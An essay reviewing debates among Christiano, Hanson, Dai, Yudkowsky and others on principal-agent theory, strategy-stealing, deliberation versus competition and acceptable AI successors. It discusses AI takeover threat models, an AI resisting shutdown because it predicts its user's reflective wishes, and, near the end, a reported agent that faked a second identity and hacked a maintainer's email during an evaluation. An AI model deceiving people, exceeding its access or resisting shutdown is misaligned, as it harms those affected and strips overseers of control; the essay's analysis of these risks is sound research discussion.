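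Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed this research in 2020 and concluded that its results transfer poorly to AI. Despite a long search and talks with several contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the principal is less able to reason than the agent. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. The economist Daniel Garrett told them it is easy to write a model in which the principal is unaware of some actions and accidentally rewards the agent for something disastrous. Economists have shown little interest in such models because the conclusion follows so directly from the assumption. Principal-agent models also usually assume that contracts can be enforced. Hanson's young monarch relies on something similar, since other adults can punish a disloyal regent.

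When Carlier and Davidson asked Christiano whether his scenario required enormous rents, he said it did not. Ordinary rents would make AI systems collectively richer. Humans might become richer too, just as Americans gain in absolute terms from a rising China, but they would hold a smaller share of influence over the future and could suffer badly in a later conflict. Models of agency measure what the agent extracts while doing its job, so if a worker buys a gun with his wages and later shoots his employer, the shooting does not count as an agency cost.

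This brings Christiano closer to a worry that Hanson had set aside. Hanson acknowledged in his post that useful AIs might save their earnings and eventually control most capital, but he took Christiano to be saying something else. If AI systems get rich through rents, the size of those rents still matters, and on this point the review gives Hanson some support. AI systems are easy to copy, so competition among them might keep rents low. Wei Dai also pointed out that a standard model with imperfect monitoring produces no rents, and the reviewers weakened their claim from saying that AI agents would earn rents to saying that they could.

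Hanson was not persuaded by the rest. He replied that any theory can be accused of resting on unproven assumptions. He also argued that real principals often don't know what their agents might do, so if existing models missed much of the problem, economists would have had good reason to build better ones. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) likewise argues that economists have already defined much of what AI researchers call scheming. That is a good reason to use their concepts, but modest rents in models where the principal understands her situation are weak evidence about an agent she cannot understand or restrain.

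### The strategy-stealing assumption

If what matters is humanity's share of influence, we need to know what could reduce it. Christiano addressed this in *The strategy-stealing assumption* in September 2019. The name comes from a game theory proof that the second player in noughts and crosses cannot have a winning strategy. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy herself, because an extra mark never hurts. Both players would then be able to guarantee a win, which is impossible.

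Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and 99 groups of humans control 1% each. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI, there are 100 equal competitors, and by symmetry each can expect 1% of the future. Humans together can therefore expect 99%. Christiano credited this argument to Jessica Taylor.

The argument assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to shape the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has a corresponding strategy that would gain them a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to do with it, which matters because people do not yet know what they want in the long run. Strategies for gathering resources are the easiest to copy. An aligned AI can make money exactly as an unaligned one does and pay it into a different account. Other strategies are harder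 to copy. Working mainly with those who share one's values helps a group more the more common its values are, so a majority can copy this strategy from a minority but not the reverse.

Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail, and thought alignment was the most important. For example, if every smart AI inevitably wanted paperclips, building one would help only people who wanted paperclips.

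Several other failures come from human weaknesses. People have to stay alive, at least while they work out what they want, so an AI that does not need them could threaten to release a plague. An AI that serves whatever a person wants is also vulnerable to anyone who can change what that person wants. People could protect themselves by avoiding almost all contact with each other, but few would accept that. Persuasion might also favour simple ideologies over subtler values, even among humans. Christiano considered this more important than the other dangers of manipulation because it could matter before AI becomes powerful.

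A minority can also make threats that a majority cannot copy. If 1% of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it, the other 99% gain nothing by making the same threat. Christiano had no firm view on how serious this was. Reckless agents could take risks that cautious ones would refuse, although he thought a deliberate attack was more likely than an accident to cause extinction. AIs with clearly defined goals might also find it easier to compromise and act together. One commenter objected that an AI with 1% of the resources could hide and kill nearly everyone in a surprise attack, and that humans could not do the same to an enemy they did not know about. Christiano thought a large human coalition need not copy a minority's strategy if it can stop the minority from carrying it out, but to do that it must know the threat exists.

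Christiano was less worried about value drift between human generations. His own values had come from many generations, each replacing the last, so he was willing to trust his successors in the same way. He also thought machines might well make most decisions within 60 years, which would make handing over to a new generation optional.

The last item on the list refers back to *Why might the future be good?*. People care about much besides the distant future, while an unaligned AI may care about nothing else. If the AI puts everything it has into long-run influence and humans put in only a tenth, their contributions are 1 and 9.9. The AI's share of the future is then

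1 / (1 + 9.9) ≈ 9%

instead of 1%. Christiano suggested counting only the part of human preferences that concerns the long term, as he had in 2013. On that approach, the AI gains a one-time advantage because impatient people drop out of the contest, but the patient humans who remain can match it from then on. He added that a majority might recover even this loss by taxing savers.

Dai thought this was "too glib", because if people would care much more about the long term after careful thought, even a one-time loss could mean losing much of the universe's potential value. Christiano was also worried about people neglecting the future. He was particularly concerned that some would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time, and said this failure probably belonged on his list.

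Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked how humans would come to hold 99% of the world. He expected unaligned systems to end up with most of the resources if developers could not align AI but used it anyway. *What failure looks like* gives another reason to doubt the 99% figure. Humans may own that much on paper, but if influence-seeking systems manage half of it for their own ends, people control less than 50%.

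### Dai's objection about deference

Dai's main objection applies even to AI that is corrigible, as Christiano proposed, which roughly means that it keeps its users informed and in control. An AI that defers to its users' mistakes will do worse than one that understands what its user really wants and pursues it with superhuman planning, and unaligned rivals will exploit those mistakes. People may also be unable to understand a rival's strategy well enough to copy it. Dai concluded that without a detailed account of how an AI could both defer and compete, Christiano had no good reason to treat strategy-stealing as the default.

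Christiano replied that an AI could defer to a user without carrying out her bad business plan. She could ask it to make money and keep her in control of it, or to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". The AI would choose the means, drawing on everything unaligned AIs know about which resources are useful. Dai suspected him of using a narrow idea of the user's wishes when he argued for safety and a much broader one when he argued for competitiveness. Christiano explained that he meant what the user would want on reflection, even if she could not currently tell whether she was in control.

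That makes the AI more competitive but weakens the user's direct control over it. Dai pointed out that such an AI might resist when the user tried to switch it off, if it believed that on reflection she would want it to keep running. Christiano replied that a well-calibrated AI with a good understanding of people should be right on average when it decides not to defer. The user would then depend on the AI to predict her considered judgement correctly, and her rivals would have a strong reason to influence how she reached it.

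## Keeping deliberation apart from competition, and the differences with Hanson and Yudkowsky

In 2021 Christiano asked how people could reach considered judgements while under pressure from rivals. He used "deliberation" to mean thinking about what we want, learning about the world, resolving disagreements and finding better ways to do all of this. "Competition" covered making money, racing to build infrastructure, running political campaigns and advertisements, and fighting wars. He worried that competition pushes people to adopt whichever ideologies spread best and to hand decisions to whichever AI is available first. People who deliberate can instead hold views they really believe and wait to delegate until they trust an AI's judgement more than their own.

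One way to protect deliberation is to pause competition. Suppose Alice and Bob agree to stop competing until they know what they want. They would have to give up more than fighting, because any economic development might give one of them an advantage later. Christiano did not dismiss a pause but thought people would probably need a stop-gap. He proposed decoupling, which means arranging things so that people's conclusions about their values do not depend on who is winning the competition for resources.

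Without AI, Alice and Bob could compete now and deliberate later, but years of competing would change them. With aligned AI, each could leave the competing to a system that makes money, fights wars and keeps its owner safe. Their own efforts would eventually be too small to affect the contest, so they could spend their time thinking and later tell their AIs how to use the influence the AIs had gained. The plan needs something like the strategy-stealing assumption, since Alice's AI must keep pace with rivals that have no owner to protect.

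If the AIs are misaligned, Alice's best way to keep up with Bob may be to build systems whose goal is to compete, and those systems end up competing with her too. Society then pursues whatever goals the most competent AI systems typically pursue. Christiano had no settled answer to humanity's moral disagreements, but he thought the answer clearly should not depend on which values are easiest to give an AI.

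He imagined the deliberation as rather ordinary. He expected explosive economic growth and something close to technological maturity within 50 to 100 years, but he thought many people alive today would go on living recognisable lives. They would raise new generations and change human nature slowly, because they would still have to decide what to do with the universe.

### Persuasion, power and the uses of competition

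Persuasion is part of both deliberation and competition. Alice needs to talk to Bob to learn from him, but in the same conversation he can filter the evidence and play on her fears. Each has a motive to become smarter quickly to manipulate the other, even if both would prefer to go slowly. They could deliberate separately for a long time, but they would learn less, and when they met again neither could be sure that the other had not turned hostile. Christiano did not think intent alignment solved this problem, and he did not expect anyone to separate deliberation from competition completely. One commenter pointed out that in a strange enough situation Alice may have no definite wishes for her AI to infer. The AI must then ask her to deliberate about the competition it was supposed to keep away from her.

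Another difficulty is that the balance of power can shift while people deliberate. While neither knows who will win, Alice and Bob would both gladly promise to treat the loser with respect. But if they talk slowly while their AIs compete at full speed, one of them may be far ahead before they agree on anything. Christiano suggested, though he called such ideas "pretty weird", that they could quickly make one small agreement, such as not looking at the result until they had settled the rest. They could also agree to divide resources later according to a prediction of what they would have decided without knowing who won.

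Competition is also useful because it normally reduces the influence of people who deliberate badly or carelessly. If people keep their resources however badly they deliberate, Alice may never think seriously about what to do with hers, Bob's community may reason so poorly that it reaches insane conclusions, and a careless third person may eventually build a misaligned AI. Christiano found it scary to lose this check, but he still favoured decoupling deliberation from competition. He hoped to keep some safer forms of competition, such as states competing to be good places to live.

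The case of Alice is in tension with Christiano's 2013 argument, in which he expected people who care as little about the future as she does to lose out. Decoupling would protect her share, so the better it works, the weaker the selection for patience.

### How much value bad deliberation might lose

Wei Dai doubted that people could deliberate well without competitive pressure. He suggested that present standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because other societies wanted to avoid conquest or match European living standards. Without that pressure, the standards might drift at random, as fashions in clothing do, because people hold beliefs partly as signals to others. New technology could also disrupt them unintentionally, as Dai thought cable news and social media had recently done. Another comment raised the question of what would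 happen to discussion once AIs did the competing, since people now think and argue largely to gain status, careers and allies.

Dai expected bad deliberation to lose more than half of the future's potential value. On that estimate, humanity could lose most of the value even if it solved alignment completely. Christiano guessed that 10% would be lost to failures that the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10% to harder ones. He thought competition might halve the first loss but would do little about the second, so by his figures, giving up competitive discipline would lose about five percentage points.

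Christiano saw little evidence that permanent backsliding would be widespread, and said that threats of violence and insecure property, which decoupling is meant to remove, are essential to many of the scenarios where societies backslide. Dai replied that nobody could have direct evidence about the far future, but that he could already see severe backsliding on both sides of American politics. Someone he had once trusted with much of his money now feared for Dai's life because Dai was going to get a COVID vaccine. Dai asked what would make people "snap out of" such beliefs. His examples show that people can reason badly under ordinary competition, but they are weak evidence about what would happen without it.

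Christiano thought most of the avoidable loss came from the chance that people would use AI to lock in a mistaken view before they had time to reconsider. This was one of his largest concerns about AI after alignment, and he was inclined to restrict some kinds of binding commitment. He thought totalitarian governments were a small part of the risk. He considered bad deliberation as a whole comparable in importance to alignment, and guessed that people were investing 10 to 100 times less in it.

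A reader asked whether a race into space would leave any time to deliberate. Christiano estimated that society would lose about a billionth of the future's value for each year of delay, so even a thousand years would lose only a millionth. A group that waited while others launched could lose much more. He expected strong global coordination before anyone colonised space, but conceded that the ten years or more he had imagined for biological humans to deliberate "might just not be realistic". His best guess was that people would quickly reach agreements protecting those who wanted to move slowly. Decoupling deliberation from competition would then need some of the same coordination that makes a pause so hard.

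### Whether competition would stop shaping values

One critic complained that alignment researchers, including Christiano, usually assume, rather than show, that values will escape competition. The critic thought there was at least a 30% chance that competition would keep shaping values indefinitely.

The critic argued that a far-sighted altruist can match a ruthless rival only if she can ensure with little effort that her successors share her values. A rival that is happy with any powerful successor can skip checking its successors' values, experiment with new designs and copy itself freely. Some countries have lost control of colonies that became very influential. The parallel is loose, because a country cannot copy its citizens exactly or restore them to an earlier state.

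Much depends on whether checking reduces the altruist's wealth repeatedly or only once. Suppose it lowers her growth from 5% a year to 4.9%. Her rival's wealth then doubles relative to hers about every 730 years, and after 5,000 years it has gained more than a hundredfold. If the loss happens only once, as with Shulman's Eudaimonians and their few extra lines of instruction, she falls behind by a fixed fraction. The critic speculated that recklessness is most advantageous where there are unclaimed resources or new kinds of mind to build. In that case altruists would be in most danger during a long period of expansion and invention, and safer after it. Carlsmith's (2025) *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* likewise treats the possibility that good values have inherent disadvantages as the hardest version of the problem.

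If the critic is right, AIs that compete on behalf of Alice and Bob will gradually lose to less loyal systems. AIs that care only about paperclips will also lose, which makes the outcome less bleak. The critic guessed that a future of competing and diversifying AIs would be about 10% as good as one that humans controlled.

Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, asks what could end competition. He defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Nobody could have organised a worldwide decision to keep foraging.

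Assadi identifies three conditions that might prevent such a future. A world government could ban practices that are advantageous but unwanted. Independent states could coordinate strongly enough to do the same. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that groups could ignore their competitors. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

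provided that humanity does not die out or lose control to AI first. Assadi gives no numbers. Someone who puts each of the three probabilities at one half gets at least 12.5%. To bring the bound below 1% with three equal probabilities, one must be about 78% confident of each condition in turn.

Assadi places Christiano's 2013 argument under the third condition, because patient groups can compete hard now and pursue their values once they are safe from attack. The argument therefore depends on such a time coming. If it never does, altruists might keep their share of resources forever but never be able to use it for anything they care about. The expansion of the universe will eventually put groups of galaxies out of each other's reach, but only after tens of billions of years.

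Advanced AI might help with the other two conditions by enforcing agreements and preserving values without error. Assadi warns that a world government could become a permanent tyranny, and that even a government lasting a million years would leave most of the future open to competition. He also suspects that deliberate efforts may achieve little, because a decision to stop competition is less likely to matter the more competition drives history.

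### Which successors would be acceptable

If people cannot keep control, it matters how good the systems that replace them would be. In 2018 Christiano called this perhaps the highest-impact question in moral philosophy. He called an AI a good successor if he would rather hand it the world than accept a 90% chance of aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If extinction has zero value, a good successor must be worth at least 90% as much as an aligned AI.

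He guessed that unaligned AIs flourishing on their own terms would recover about 25% of the expected value lost by failing at alignment, but thought that further reflection could take the figure to zero or above 90%. He distrusted the common feeling that we should welcome whatever our AI descendants decide to do. He found it just as realistic to picture an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising some analogue of profit as to compare AIs to children, as people with this feeling do. He also warned that developers could make such a system seem more human than humans do. Its welfare might deserve concern, but that would not make its plans good. By contrast, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that people who expect little from unaligned AI often rely on a stereotype, the paperclip maximiser.

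Christiano thought some unaligned AIs would be good successors. In an example he called implausible and "completely insane", we would simulate evolution until it produced a civilisation slightly less mature than ours. We would then give that civilisation control if tests showed that its members would do the same for others. If every decent civilisation followed this rule, they would in effect swap worlds, and each would avoid risking extinction. He argued partly from the golden rule and partly from decision theory, since someone might be running the same test on us. He still preferred aligned AI, because it would give people more time to think before doing anything irreversible.

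### Where Hanson and Yudkowsky differ from him

Hanson expects selection to continue under nearly any political arrangement. In *On Evolved Values* (2021), he argues that it would favour those who gain influence over the government in a world democracy, and those who win over the ruler in an autocracy. Only a civilisation-wide government strong enough to halt most change could stop it, and only until that civilisation met aliens. He thinks this stasis would risk a slow "rot" and would not be worthwhile.

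Yudkowsky's view suggests that selection could end much sooner, though this is an inference. Assadi quotes him writing in 2022 that "any system of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent". AIs that could do this would not need to keep competing, and the values they held at that point might determine the future. Assadi doubts this would be so easy, because AIs built by machine learning may not understand their own code much better than we understand our brains. Christiano hopes for global coordination before space colonisation, so he is closer to Yudkowsky than to Hanson on whether selection can end, but he wants people to take part in ending it.

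Hanson and Christiano agree more about the behaviour that selection favours than about the motives. Both expect the winners to act as if they wanted lasting influence. Hanson predicts that our descendants, biological or artificial, will come to know "directly and abstractly" that they simply value having more descendants, because this helps them choose well in unfamiliar environments. Christiano's altruist wants influence only for what she can do with it later. Neither presented his view as a reply to the other, so the contrast is inferred. It depends on how much effort it takes to keep reasoning from a distant goal to the need for influence. This should take a capable planner very little effort, though Mallen's argument that training may gradually remove such reasoning gives Hanson some support. Yudkowsky's 2007 view of where natural selection would eventually lead is close to Hanson's,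 but if superintelligent AI arrives first, the accidents of its training matter more.

The three differ most clearly about successors. Hanson has long accepted that distant descendants will be weird, and he would not stop evolution to prevent it. Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that a future that fails to inherit human values in detail would have almost no value. Christiano wants to judge each kind of successor separately, and has a weak intuition that goodness does not depend on very detailed facts about a civilisation's history. His most favourable example, however, is a society of evolved beings, so someone could accept it and still agree with Yudkowsky about AIs produced by training.

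Their advice differs accordingly. In *For Long-Term Influence, Pick A Side*, Hanson warns that people who try to help everyone equally weaken the families, firms, nations and other groups that carry their own tendencies forward. He advises them to support some groups that favour themselves over rivals. For example, a community devoted to a literary style cannot preserve it without families to raise readers and a nation to defend them. Christiano's altruists could avoid this dependence if, as he imagined in 2014, machines did all their work and shared their values. This reply is also inferred, and it assumes that alignment succeeds. Since 2023, Yudkowsky has called for an indefinite worldwide halt to training the most powerful AI systems.

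### Christiano's position in November 2026

*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Christiano warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. He described a Claude agent that posted malicious code on GitHub during a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. When a human maintainer got in its way, the agent created a second identity that posed as a user and vouched for the request. It also hacked the maintainer's email. This was a small-scale case of a system using persuasion as a weapon while pursuing an assigned task.

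Wells gives his definition of a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and being in charge, as humans are today. Someone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano said that even if nobody died, it would be "sort of the end of human sovereignty and self-determination". He wrote of a similar fear in 2021, that people might lose control over how their values evolve.

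He has also moved towards a partial pause. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better, because if they later slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal their models or methods and race ahead. Christiano now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee, but was speaking as a private citizen. He thought the security work would take at least months, possibly six to twelve. He told Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and that the hope is that AIs will work out a solution during the intelligence explosion. He admitted that few people share his view on stopping algorithmic work, but thought a pause was reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI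 and Anthropic agreed on one.
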